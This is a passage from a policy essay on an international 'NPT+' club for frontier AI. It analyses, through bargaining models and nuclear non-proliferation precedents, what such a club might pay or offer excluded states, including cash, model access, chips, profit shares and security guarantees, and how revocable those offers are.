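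The most familiar baseline is a world with no club, where today's mix of trade, export controls and freely published models continues. Compared with that world, a middle power loses whatever chance it had of building transformative AI, alone or with partners, along with the bargaining power that chance gave it. A poor state loses little at first if it keeps access to AI. It would lose more if the club also stopped developers from publishing model weights, since free models are often its best alternative to a foreign AI service.

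An unrestricted race would also remove today's controls, so every state could build as fast as it was able. A capable rival might win such a race, so its loss from exclusion could be far larger measured against this baseline than against the no-club baseline. A middle power might fall hopelessly behind anyway, in which case it would lose less from exclusion than its ambitions suggest. Poor states would face the dangers of a race they had no real prospect of winning.

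Club members would probably prefer a third baseline, a world without the club in which AI causes a catastrophe. Compared with that, excluded states have lost nothing and owe the club their survival. But the club deserves full credit only if catastrophe was certain without it and is impossible with it. Neither is likely, and the members could still cause a catastrophe themselves.

A more realistic comparison includes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a state's prospects are worth 110 if a race ends well, 100 if it is excluded and all goes well, and 0 after a catastrophe. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the race is worth 99 on average. If the club halves that chance to 5 percent, exclusion is worth 95, which leaves the state 4 worse off. The club would have to cut the chance to 1 percent for the state to break even. If the initial chance were higher or the economic loss from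 exclusion smaller, the state could be better off excluded, even without any payment.

These baselines measure loss, and which of them is morally right is a separate question. The lowest payment a state would accept depends instead on what it could get by refusing once the club exists, because refusing to sign would not bring back the world without a club.

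## When would compensation persuade a state to stay out?

Compensation persuades a state to stay out when the state prefers accepting the offer and keeping to it over its outside option, the best it could do if it refused. The club must also gain more from the state's restraint than it pays. Both conditions can hold at first and fail a few years later, so much of the theory concerns promises that must last through a change in power.

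### The price of one state's restraint

The figures in this example are invented. A state is considering an AI programme that would cost $30 billion and have a 10 percent chance of winning $500 billion. That chance is worth $50 billion on average, so the programme has an expected value of $20 billion after costs. If the state cares only about average outcomes and trusts the club completely, an offer of just over $20 billion will persuade it.

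The club must offer more if the state doubts that it will pay. If the state thinks promised money has only a 50% chance of arriving, the club must promise $40 billion for the offer to be worth $20 billion to the state. Paying half in advance reduces the total to about $26.7 billion, because the state gets $13.3 billion at once and a 50% chance of the other $13.3 billion, which is worth about $6.7 billion.

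Denial lowers the price. Export controls that cut the chance of success to 7 percent would reduce the programme's expected value to $5 billion. At 6 percent the programme would only break even, and the club would hardly need to pay at all. (Whether a price that coercion has lowered is a fair one is a separate matter.)

| Case | Expected value of building | Smallest promise that matches it |
|---|---|---|
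| Payment is certain | $20bn | $20bn |
| Payment has a 0.5 probability of arriving | $20bn | $40bn |
| Half comes in advance, and the rest has a 0.5 probability of arriving | $20bn | About $26.7bn |
| Export controls cut the chance of success to 7 percent, and payment has a 0.5 probability of arriving | $5bn | $10bn |

Now suppose the club gains $60 billion if this state doesn't build. If payment is certain and there are no export controls, any price between $20 billion and $60 billion leaves both sides better off. Powell (2006) makes the same point about war. Because fighting usually destroys resources, both sides would usually prefer some peaceful division. Distrust can still prevent a deal. A club that intends to pay won't promise more than $60 billion, so if the state thinks the chance of payment is below one in three, no offer the club would honor is worth $20 billion to the state.

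Paying in advance also leaves the state with less reason to comply. Once it has received the $13.3 billion, only the remaining $6.7 billion in expected payments depends on what it does next, while the programme is still worth $20 billion. It would do better to keep the money and build. The $26.7 billion is therefore enough to persuade the state to sign, but not to stay out afterwards, unless it hands over something it can't quickly replace, such as its chips, when it receives the advance.

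In *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin study a related case, in which a potential aggressor extracts concessions by threatening war. They find that when neither side can bind itself, a continuous stream of transfers works better than a lump sum. But they find that there may be no self-enforcing agreement if the parties dislike risk.

### Paying a state not to build, year after year

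The best-developed theory of such payments concerns nuclear weapons. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models a rising state that could build them and a declining state that would lose power if it did. The declining state can make concessions, and the rising state then either accepts them or pays to build the weapons. The declining state may also be able to threaten preventive war. The game has no last round, so each side can respond if the other changes course.

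The rising state stays out without compensation if the declining state credibly threatens war or if building the weapons costs too much. Otherwise, the declining state offers concessions in line with the weapons programme's value, and the rising state accepts immediately. The agreement lasts because the rising state would start building if the concessions stopped. Both states are better off because they share the money that the weapons would have cost.

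A very cheap programme can make a deal harder to reach. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post about an earlier version of the theory, explains that when nuclear weapons cost too little to build, the rising state gains so much bargaining power that its rival loses interest in paying. The cost has to be low enough to make the state's threat to build believable, but high enough that the state would rather not carry it out. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) argues that rising states sometimes benefit when nuclear weapons become more expensive for them to build. Applied to AI, this means export controls could hurt an excluded state by reducing the compensation it can demand, or help it by making the club willing to bargain.

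Spaniel gives two main reasons why these deals fail. The rival may not know how capable the state is or what it has already done, so its best offer may leave some chance that the state builds anyway. And a state that expects to lose its ability to build has reason to refuse, because its rival will stop paying once it can't build. Export controls can therefore backfire, because a state that expects them to keep tightening may start a programme while it still can, even though the club's current offer is worth more than the programme.

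The theory only partly fits AI. As Duck of Minerva describes it, the rising state builds weapons to win a larger share of benefits that the two sides already dispute. AI would also create new wealth, so a state that stayed out would give up growth as well as leverage. The earlier version of the theory assumes that nobody can develop the weapons in secret. A club could probably see a huge data centre, but might not notice a stolen copy of a model or a modest programme running on rented chips.

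### Sharing technology with a state that falls behind

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, model an AI race directly. (Trager also co-wrote the NPT+ proposal.) The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each has a stock of basic AI knowledge. In every period the game runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, an accident, both or neither. An accident hurts both states, whoever caused it.
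3. Both learn whether a discovery has reached transformative AI, whose distance nobody knows beforehand. If one has, neither state has any more moves.
4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge chooses how much to share.

The leader gets the full value of knowledge that only it has, while the two states split the value of knowledge they both have. In every later period, the first state to reach transformative AI receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

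Without an agreement, the laggard either races to the end or drops out once it is far enough behind. Under the sharing agreement, it does no research, and the leader passes on one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does research or the leader withholds knowledge, both return to their non-cooperative strategies for good. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and both sides face fewer accidents.

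Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. When basic AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out, sometimes without any sharing. When they bring moderate benefits and transformative AI matters a great deal, Stafford and Trager find a "Goldilocks" range of gaps in which both sides accept a deal. In one numerical illustration, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, while at two discoveries both sides accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears losing.

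Higher stakes can make agreement easier because they give the leader more reason to buy off a competitor. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race a quarter as harmful in the same illustration, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse. If basic advances are valuable enough, however, both states race regardless of the gap. The enormous sums American companies now spend on AI suggest this case is worth taking seriously.

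The results are discouraging for poor states. A leader might still share technology with a state far behind it to prevent harmful accidents, but only if that state would otherwise do risky research, so a state that would do no research has nothing to trade. The results are harder to apply to China, because the model measures gaps in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries correspond to Finke's seven-month gap.

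Stafford and Trager also ask whether the leader could pay cash instead. Cash sometimes works, including in some cases where sharing technology doesn't. But it fails in some cases where sharing works, particularly when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably far away. Under cash payments, the laggard's knowledge stays the same while the leader advances, so the leader has less and less reason to pay.

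The worked example can show how such a deal unravels. Suppose the leader's progress cuts the excluded state's chance of success from 10 percent at the start of the first year to 8 percent a year later and 6 percent a year after that. The value of building then falls from $20 billion to $10 billion to nothing. Suppose also that the club pays at the end of each year and cares only about preventing this programme. At the end of the second year, the club has no reason to pay, because the state no longer gains from building. The state expects this, so it would build at the start of that year, while building is still worth $10 billion. But then the club has no reason to pay at the end of the first year either, because the state would build anyway. The state therefore builds immediately, although both sides would have preferred a deal.

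Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. That creates a dilemma for a non-proliferation club, because its promise is believable when the excluded state can still build transformative AI, and the club wants to remove that ability. Structured access probably has the same weakness as cash, because using a model doesn't teach a state how to make one. Stafford and Trager mention it as an alternative but don't model it.

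Some versions of the model relax the assumption that each side can watch the other. In one, the laggard can do research secretly, although an accident would expose it. Agreement is still possible in some cases, such as when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

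The model leaves out war, sabotage and every state other than the two competitors. It also leaves out export controls that make building harder only for the laggard, since research costs both states the same. The biggest gap for NPT+ is that the game ends when either state reaches transformative AI. The sharing agreement compensates the laggard before that point, while it could still race. NPT+ members would need a reason to keep compensating other states afterwards, and the model doesn't provide one.

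### Promises that weaken as the club grows stronger

A club's promise to compensate excluded states has a commitment problem if those states can see that the club will later have reason to break it. The problem gets worse as the members' technology improves. They become richer, so paying costs them relatively less, but they also have less to fear from the excluded states. Once an excluded state has dismantled its programme, it may never again have as much bargaining power as it had just before signing.

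Rapid shifts in power make this more difficult. Powell (2004) finds that large, rapid changes in relative power can leave bargainers with only wasteful outcomes, even when a better settlement exists in principle. If power shifts slowly, each side can adjust the terms along the way. Transformative AI might shift it so quickly that the excluded state has no time to respond to a missed payment.

Instead of money, the club could offer something that gives the excluded state more bargaining power, but it would then be giving away power as well as wealth. Fearon models this kind of bargaining with two states dividing territory, where today's division affects each side's odds of winning a later war. Chips and technical knowledge resemble territory in this respect. A club might give a state $20 billion worth of medicine but refuse to give it $20 billion worth of chips, even though the chips would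 make the promise more believable.

Paying in stages could help, with the state giving up a small part of its capability for each payment, because neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. This arrangement becomes difficult near the end, when the state has little left to give up and the club has less reason to keep paying. Outside enforcement, or the club's wish to look reliable to other states, might keep the payments going after that.

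### Paying states that would never have built

The $60 billion bargain involved only one state. Suppose nine others, which would never have built transformative AI, also claim to need $20 billion each to stay out. If the club can't tell them from the real builder, paying all ten would cost $200 billion for restraint worth $60 billion. Each $20 billion payment would bring an average benefit of only $6 billion, so the club should refuse them all. The real builder then goes ahead, although a deal with it alone would have left $40 billion for the two sides to divide.

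Export controls lower the payment the builder would accept, but they also reduce the harm that the payments are meant to prevent. If controls cut the chance of success to 7 percent, the builder would accept $5 billion, and paying all ten states would cost the club $50 billion if every state trusted it completely. But if the club's gain from restraint falls in proportion to the chance of success, that gain is only $42 billion, and the deal fails again. It would work only if at least about 45 percent of the original $60 billion came from preventing the attempt itself, for example by avoiding accidents, because export controls that only make success less likely would not reduce that part of the gain.

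Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why identical offers are expensive: each has to be large enough for the state that finds compliance most costly. In his model, a cartel of nuclear states offers a payment for giving up the weapon and threatens a penalty for refusing. The smallest payment that works is:

*payment = strength of local rivalry − cost of building − penalty for refusing*

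In a non-proliferation cartel, states that would lose little by complying join on the treaty's general terms. States that would lose a moderate amount need extra incentives, negotiated individually. The cartel leaves out states that would lose a great deal, and may punish them for not taking part. An AI cartel would therefore give restricted parties different amounts of compensation and impose penalties on non-parties.

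Separate offers save money only if the club knows what each state would have done. Verdier assumes that everyone knows every state's costs, so his model doesn't have to deal with false claims. An AI club would have to screen states with a test that distinguishes real builders from pretenders. It could look for chips, power supplies, experienced researchers and past training runs, or it could ask states to surrender equipment before being paid, since the nine pretenders would have little to hand over.

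A test based on visible capacity also rewards states for acquiring it. This is a form of moral hazard, in which protection or payment encourages the behaviour that makes it necessary. If a token programme costs $5 billion and qualifies a state for $20 billion, each of the nine gains $15 billion by starting one. Together they would spend $45 billion on programmes they never wanted, and the bill would return to $200 billion.

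Bas and Coe argue in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) that nuclear deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, rather than in between. A late deal has to be more generous, even though the other side can enforce it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse a smaller early one and keep building. They report that the historical record supports these predictions. Volpe similarly argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015) that some states stop just short of nuclear weapons because the ability to make the material for them helps win concessions from allies and adversaries.

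The club could pay only for capacity that existed before it announced its offer. This would remove the incentive to set up token programmes, but a state that became a serious contender later would get nothing. The club would then have to either admit new claimants, which would bring back the moral hazard, or rely on denial. States could also take the money and cheat. Verdier treats this risk as a separate form of moral hazard and adds a further penalty for states that inspectors catch.

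### When states care who gains more

So far, we have assumed that the club and the excluded state care only about their own gains. States often care about relative gains too, meaning how well they do compared with others. A state might turn down a deal that makes it richer if a rival would gain more, particularly if the rival could turn that wealth into military power.

In the worked example, suppose each side counts every dollar of the other's gain from the deal as a loss of 50 cents. If payment is certain, the excluded state now needs at least $33.3 billion instead of $20 billion, and the club will pay at most $46.7 billion instead of $60 billion. If each counts the other's gain as a full dollar lost, the only payment both would accept is $40 billion, which splits the gain equally. A small disagreement about the size of the gain would then prevent a deal.

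Stafford and Trager build a similar rivalry into their model, in which a leader that shares a piece of knowledge loses half of that knowledge's value. The club's own gain from a deal therefore doesn't show whether it will agree. A great power might willingly pay a poor state whose growth doesn't threaten it, but refuse a much better deal with a rival.

Excluded states also compare themselves with their neighbours. In 1963, according to Verdier, Sweden's prime minister told the United States that his country's decision on nuclear weapons would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. A state might likewise accept a small payment to stay out of AI if its regional rival also stayed out, but demand much more if the rival joined the club. Verdier's formula leaves this out, because in his model each state needs the same payment whether or not its rival signs.

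Relative gains may be less of an obstacle when more states are involved. Verdier cites Snidal's argument that adding states makes bargaining less zero-sum. If a dozen states receive similar payments, no single neighbour gains much on the others. That is a reason to make the same offer to every state in a region, although doing so reduces the savings from paying each state a different amount.

### Building, buying or joining a counter-coalition

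A state that refuses the club could build transformative AI itself, buy access from a rival supplier or join other states in opposing the club. The compensation it would require depends on the best of these options. If buying from a rival would leave the state in the example $25 billion better off, the club would save nothing by cutting the value of the state's own programme from $20 billion to $5 billion. The club would still have to offer more than $25 billion or stop the sale.

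Compensating excluded states is most valuable if China stays outside the club. If China joined, most of these states would be cheaper to persuade. But China would presumably want something in return for giving them up as customers, so the club might end up paying one large member instead of many small outsiders.

A counter-coalition could partly overcome this weakness by combining the markets and supplies of states that can't compete alone. One proposal would have middle powers sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing artificial superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on penalties for dangerous research, rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

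The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The United States and China produce about 42 percent of world GDP in the IMF data, so a coalition that included neither would need roughly a third of everyone else's output. This would probably require several large economies, some of which rely on the American military for protection.

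The value of this option to a state depends on who else joins. The first signatory gets almost no protection, while the one that meets the threshold could bring the whole agreement into force. The club could exploit this by making generous separate offers to a few large economies before the coalition had much power. If the coalition formed anyway, every member would have a better alternative to the club, and those separate offers would no longer be enough.

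Money may also be the wrong thing to offer these states. A government that joins because it fears superintelligence wants the club's members to stop, or at least slow down. Paying it for its own restraint doesn't remove that danger. Limits on the members' research might persuade it for less money, but the members would give up part of the advantage that makes a club attractive to the great powers.

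The counter-coalition also loses value over time. According to the proposal itself, even complete economic isolation may not deter a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach and will bring total victory. Excluded states therefore have the most bargaining power while the technology still seems distant, which is also when they are least likely to agree that it is worth organising against.

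## What could the club offer excluded states?

An AI club could offer excluded states money, access to models, computing power, technical help, a stake in AI companies or protection. It can safely share its most capable AI only in forms it can withdraw, which leaves the recipient open to pressure. Most published proposals also reserve their benefits for states that join, so states outside the club would get little.

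### The terms of the main proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives the fullest list of what members might receive. Its model is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help tailoring them to local needs, dedicated capacity to run them, support for building local expertise, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

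Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers a simpler reward, which is access to chips. A state that regulated frontier AI and followed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Other states could not, although members could reconsider if an excluded state later complied. Belfield estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so ordinary computing would continue.

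In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead the coalition and accept the same limits as other parties. All parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some existing models required, and let inspectors monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. AI chip sales would be approved by default for parties and denied by default for non-parties. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although MIRI suggests that members could prohibit that too.

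Two other proposals would have states develop AI together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative that would spread access to advanced AI or put a broad coalition in control of it. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

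| Proposal | Who may join | What a state gives up | What joiners receive | What non-parties receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Most states that accept its terms; O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies | Unregulated frontier AI, and trade that would help non-members build it | A choice of access, computing capacity, technical help and cash | Access to high-risk models only on members' terms |
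| Secure Chips Agreement | States that meet the agency's safeguards | Unregulated frontier training | Large numbers of advanced chips | No large numbers of advanced chips until they comply |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Perhaps only peaceful users, or members of a governance regime | Possibly the freedom to ignore that regime's rules | Access to advanced AI or a share in controlling it | Possible exclusion |
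| MAGIC | States that sign | Advanced AI development outside the consortium | A share of the benefits | No share of the benefits |
| MIRI's draft | All states, under American and Chinese leadership | Large training runs, some AI research and unmonitored clusters | Chips, continued use of existing AI and perhaps security | No chips by default, but remote use of monitored ones |

States that sign Belfield's or MIRI's agreement would get chips, so they would not be restricted parties. MAGIC's signatories would give up their own development but become partners in the project that replaces it. O'Keefe's list is more useful to an NPT+ club because a state could receive most of the items on it without acquiring the means to build transformative AI.

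Some proposals would spread the benefits more widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would oblige its parties to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, which could include non-parties. But the provision specifies no sum or method, so a non-party could hardly claim anything under it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the needs of Global Majority countries, roughly those in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with local capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Access would depend on "conditions of safety", which are not the same as a promise never to build.

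Membership may be the best offer to a strong middle power. Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together and share the cost. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partners differed in how much technology they received and how early they got their aircraft. A state that joined such a project would no longer need compensation for exclusion. But each new partner would reduce the existing members' control and give spies another target. Poor states could not afford a share.

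### How would each instrument work?

The ratings below are rough judgements about a club that still controls exports of advanced chips.

| Instrument | Value to recipient | Cost to club | Revocability | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Use for a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and development aid | High for poor states, low for rivals | High | Future payments only | Low while chip controls work | Suitable, but buys no promise |
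| Subsidised structured access | High where people have electricity, connections and skills | Low at first, rising with use | Almost complete | Moderate, mainly from misuse | Suitable on ordinary commercial terms |
| Dedicated capacity for running models | High for states that use AI widely | High | High in a club member's data centre, low in the recipient's | Moderate to high, because the chips may also train models | Suitable only outside the recipient's territory |
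| Local adaptation and training | High, but slow to arrive | Fairly low | Very low | Low for skills, high if developers hand over weights | Suitable for skills |
| Shares in AI companies or their profits | Rises with the companies' success | Potentially very high | Partial, because governments can freeze assets | Very low | Suitable, if members will pay without a promise in return |
| Security guarantees | Highest for threatened states | Low in peace, very high in war | High, even when the recipient most needs help | Low, unless military AI comes with them | Suitable mainly for shared defences |

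**Cash and development aid.** A government could spend cash on AI services, roads or pensions, so it may value the money more than goods that cost the club the same amount. Dennis and colleagues note that payments through a government raise worries about transparency and political interference, while direct payments to citizens mean that outsiders decide how to distribute a country's resources.

Aid for infrastructure avoids some of this difficulty, because a new cable would keep its value even if the club later withdrew its AI. In 2023 only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online, and one study that Dennis and colleagues cite found access rates of 47 percent in towns and 12 percent in the countryside.

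Cash is a low proliferation risk only while chip controls work. According to MIRI, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would have cost a little over $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity. A state that received a few billion dollars could afford a large cluster if someone were willing to sell it one.

The club could offer **subsidised structured access**, paying part of the recipient's bill for using a model. This could matter a great deal in low-income countries, where a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month in January 2025, came to at least a fifth of average annual income. Dennis and colleagues warn that customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get a lower national price. A club could reduce that problem by buying access for a country's clinics, schools and ministries instead of lowering the price for every user.

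Access for non-parties already depends on decisions made in other countries. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withheld their main AI services from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria. A club could extend these restrictions to every non-party, or it could let non-parties buy access as ordinary customers and reserve the subsidy for states that sign.

**Dedicated computing capacity.** A club could reserve chips for a recipient's users, either in a member's data centre or in a new one in the recipient's country. Unlike a subsidy, this would help when a service is full. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two ways to rent cloud capacity. Direct access to the hardware suits skilled developers who want to build their own systems, while a ready-made platform is easier to use but less flexible. A club would probably prefer the platform because it is easier to supervise.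 Cloud companies could also classify customers' work to check that nobody was using the chips to train a high-risk model.

**Local adaptation and training.** Most leading models work best in English, so many countries would need to adapt them. Developers can do this by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of data. Useful data can also come from outside the club's own companies. For example, the AI company Cohere collected material in dozens of underrepresented languages for its Aya project.

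A developer can let customers fine-tune a model without releasing its weights. But the more freedom customers have to change the model, the easier it may be for them to weaken its safeguards. Strict limits on fine-tuning make the service safer but also less useful.

Training people is less risky, although they may leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, according to a figure that Dennis and colleagues cite. Companies in club countries might recruit people whose training the club had funded. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, it is unclear whether a Frontier AI Collaborative would be an effective way to provide the education and infrastructure that underserved populations also need.

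**Shares in AI companies or their profits.** The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a promise by AI developers to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, which could be a noticeable fraction of world output. Developers would make the promise while such profits were still hypothetical. Dennis and colleagues think a legally binding promise would be more likely to last once the profits arrived, though shareholders might object to a promise of either kind.

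Suppose a developer pledges 20 percent of its profits above 1 percent of world output. If its profits reach 0.9 percent of world output, it owes nothing. If they reach 2 percent, it owes 0.2 percent of world output. The pledge could therefore pay for very large losses later, but it would do nothing for a state that suffered smaller losses in the first few years. It also isn't tied to exclusion, so a club would have to reserve part of the money for excluded states.

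AI growth bonds, which Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed in 2024, could pay out before profits become so large. In the multilateral version that Dennis and colleagues describe, governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow as those companies became more valuable, which is probably also when excluded states would lose the most. Since nobody can estimate that loss in advance, the fund would suit it better than a fixed payment. A recipient could own a share of the returns without access to any weights or chips, but the companies' home governments could still freeze its holdings.

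**Security guarantees.** A club might promise to defend a state, promise not to attack it, or give it better defences. MIRI mentions security as a benefit that could draw states into its agreement. Dennis and colleagues suggest that AI for defending against cyberattacks and detecting disease outbreaks could protect the countries that supply it as well as those that receive it. They compare this to the space surveillance data that the United States shares with other countries, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. A club would have good reason to offer such tools to non-parties, since an attack or epidemic that began there could spread to its members.

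Military defence would be harder to offer widely. The United States already promises to defend many middle powers, so a club could gain more from threatening to withdraw that promise than from repeating it. Belfield considers whether American allies could build frontier AI together if the United States left them out. He thinks their plan would lose credibility if the United States threatened to stop defending East Asia, and doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could find adequate protection elsewhere.

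### What does a state keep after a breach?

If the club pays an excluded state in cash and later discovers that the state has started a secret programme to build transformative AI, the state keeps what it has already been paid and loses only the later instalments. Paying quarterly would limit the club's loss to about three months' worth of cash.

Access is much easier to withdraw than cash, because the club can close a state's access account the same day. The state would still keep the software it has written with the model's help, its records and what its people have learned. It might also have used the model's answers to train a smaller model of its own, a technique known as distillation.

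**Chips** pose a greater risk if a state breaks its promise, because hardware for running models can often train them too. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, could complete 10²² operations in about a week. If larger clusters were equally efficient, 10,000 of the same chips could complete 10²⁶ in about four months. Belfield used that figure in 2024 to mark the frontier of AI training. A large public-service data centre might therefore contain enough chips to match the scale of a 2024 frontier training run.

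Belfield expects the threat of losing future chip supplies to discourage cheating, because chips age quickly and a state that can't buy the next generation will soon fall behind. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that MIRI cites. At that rate, a training run that would take 10,000 chips more than three years today would take the same chips about four months with the methods available two years from now, if the state could obtain those methods.

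**Model weights** are the hardest benefit to take back. A state that receives them can copy them, pass them on and try to remove their safeguards. O'Keefe warns that a state that leaves an agreement with both weights and computing power could use the model immediately and then start improving it.

Technical controls could make chips more like an access account. One option is a chip that needs regular approval from outside and slows down or stops without it. Another is to restrict the connections between chips, so that a data centre can answer users' questions but can't easily carry out a large training run. These controls can't yet withstand tampering by a determined government. In a 2025 draft, MIRI cited an estimate of two to five years to develop strong versions and said it knew of no significant progress. Weaker versions might be possible within months.

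A club can also consider how long a benefit will last after a breach. MIRI's draft places stricter limits on machines for making AI chips than on the chips themselves, even when the buyer is a party. A chip is useful for a few years, but a state with the machines could leave the agreement and keep producing chips for much longer, so selling the machines would require the consent of every executive council member.

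### Can recipients avoid becoming dependent?

The controls that let a club punish a breach also let it punish a state that has done nothing wrong. The club could threaten to close the state's account unless it made a trade concession or voted as the club wanted at the United Nations.

Suppose access to the club's AI brings a state $2 billion a year, but losing it suddenly would cost $5 billion because offices can no longer do the work without AI. If the club cuts the state off after two years, the state will have gained $4 billion and lost $5 billion. It would have been better off refusing the offer, even if it had promised nothing in return.

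A club could also create a need and then offer to meet it. Dennis and colleagues describe how AI powers might restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions. The recipient would be making concessions for something it could have bought before the restrictions. Before counting access as compensation, a state should ask whether it could have had the same access without the club.

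**Guaranteed service terms** could limit this danger by fixing the price, the quality of service, the grounds for suspension and a period of notice. A company can't guarantee these terms alone, because a contract wouldn't let it ignore a government order to suspend service, such as the American directive in June 2026 that Anthropic suspend foreign customers' access. The government would also have to accept the terms and pay if it broke them. In the example, it could deposit $5 billion with a neutral institution, which would release the money to the recipient after an unjustified cut-off.

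Notice would protect recipients, but if the club had to keep every service running for a year, a state that had broken its promise could use the model to advance its programme in the meantime. The club could instead stop AI research and offensive cyber work immediately while keeping clinics and tax offices online. Separating these uses would be difficult. Dennis and colleagues doubt that developers could easily remove the capabilities most relevant to national security, and they expect a restricted model to bring smaller benefits.

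**Having several suppliers** would help protect an excluded state from being cut off by one company or government. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 percent chance of cutting the state off in a given year. The chance that all three do so is 1 in 8,000. But if the club decides for all three, the risk returns to 1 in 20. To guard against that, the state would need at least one supplier outside the club's control, or a promise from the club's members not to suspend service together except after a proven breach.

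A state could also keep an older model on its own computers, with enough chips to run essential services. The club could never take the model back, so it would choose one it considered safe to release. If having this reserve reduced the cost of a sudden cut-off from $5 billion to $2 billion, the state in the example would finish $2 billion ahead instead of $1 billion behind, before paying for the reserve system. But the state would have to keep staff trained to use the system, and the model would fall further behind newer models unless the club supplied replacements.

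**Joint control over suspension** would prevent one government from acting alone. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every designated party had approved it. A similar system could require several parties to approve a suspension. However, if suspension required unanimous approval, a violator would need only one friendly party to protect it, and if continued service required unanimous approval, any party could end it.

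A compromise might have five keyholders, three from the club and two chosen by recipient states, and require four votes to suspend service. The club would then need the vote of at least one recipient keyholder, although those two could still protect a violator by voting together. MIRI's draft would let the executive council switch off chips remotely if inspectors couldn't verify compliance. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each would have some protection against the other, but recipient states would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

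The location of the chips may matter more than the voting rule. A government can order a data centre on its own territory to stop serving foreigners, whatever the keyholders decide. If the chips are in the recipient's country, the recipient could seize them and disable the controls. A data centre in a third country would reduce both risks if the host could resist pressure from the club and did not want to use the chips itself.

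For restricted parties, the safest combination is revocable access to the strongest models and a permanent reserve that can keep basic services running. The reserve should be large enough that a state that accepts the club's offer isn't left worse off if the offer later ends. For non-parties, a club could fund infrastructure, health tools and cyber defences without making them depend on its goodwill. It would have less reason to guarantee them access to its best models, since they would have promised nothing in return.

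### Can the benefits travel without the technology?

NPT+ depends on whether excluded states can enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the technology or its riskiest inputs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a similar question for research and suggests remote access with light monitoring for misuse. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) favours sharing more of the technology itself, through controlled flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications across borders, so that developing countries could catch up. An NPT+ club would want to withhold at least the computing power and algorithms.

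Remote access should be enough for many ordinary uses, such as translating documents or helping a nurse diagnose a patient, if the service works well in local conditions. It is less satisfactory for a company that wants to redesign a model for its own machinery, or a university that wants to study how models learn. They may need more computing power and more freedom to modify the model than the club will allow.

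The problem will become harder as models improve. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, a state with an access account could use it to help build transformative AI without receiving any chips or weights. The club could block that use, but researchers working on medicine or industrial software might need many of the same capabilities. The club would have to accept more risk or give excluded states a weaker service than its own members use.

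## Did the nuclear bargain deliver what it promised?

Governments have tried since 1953 to share the benefits of nuclear technology while withholding its most dangerous uses. States that gave up nuclear weapons got a little help with medicine, farming and electricity. The nuclear powers have been slower to keep their promise to disarm. Some benefits also went to states that never joined the bargain. Civilian help probably made weapons easier to build in a few cases.

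### From Atoms for Peace to the NPT

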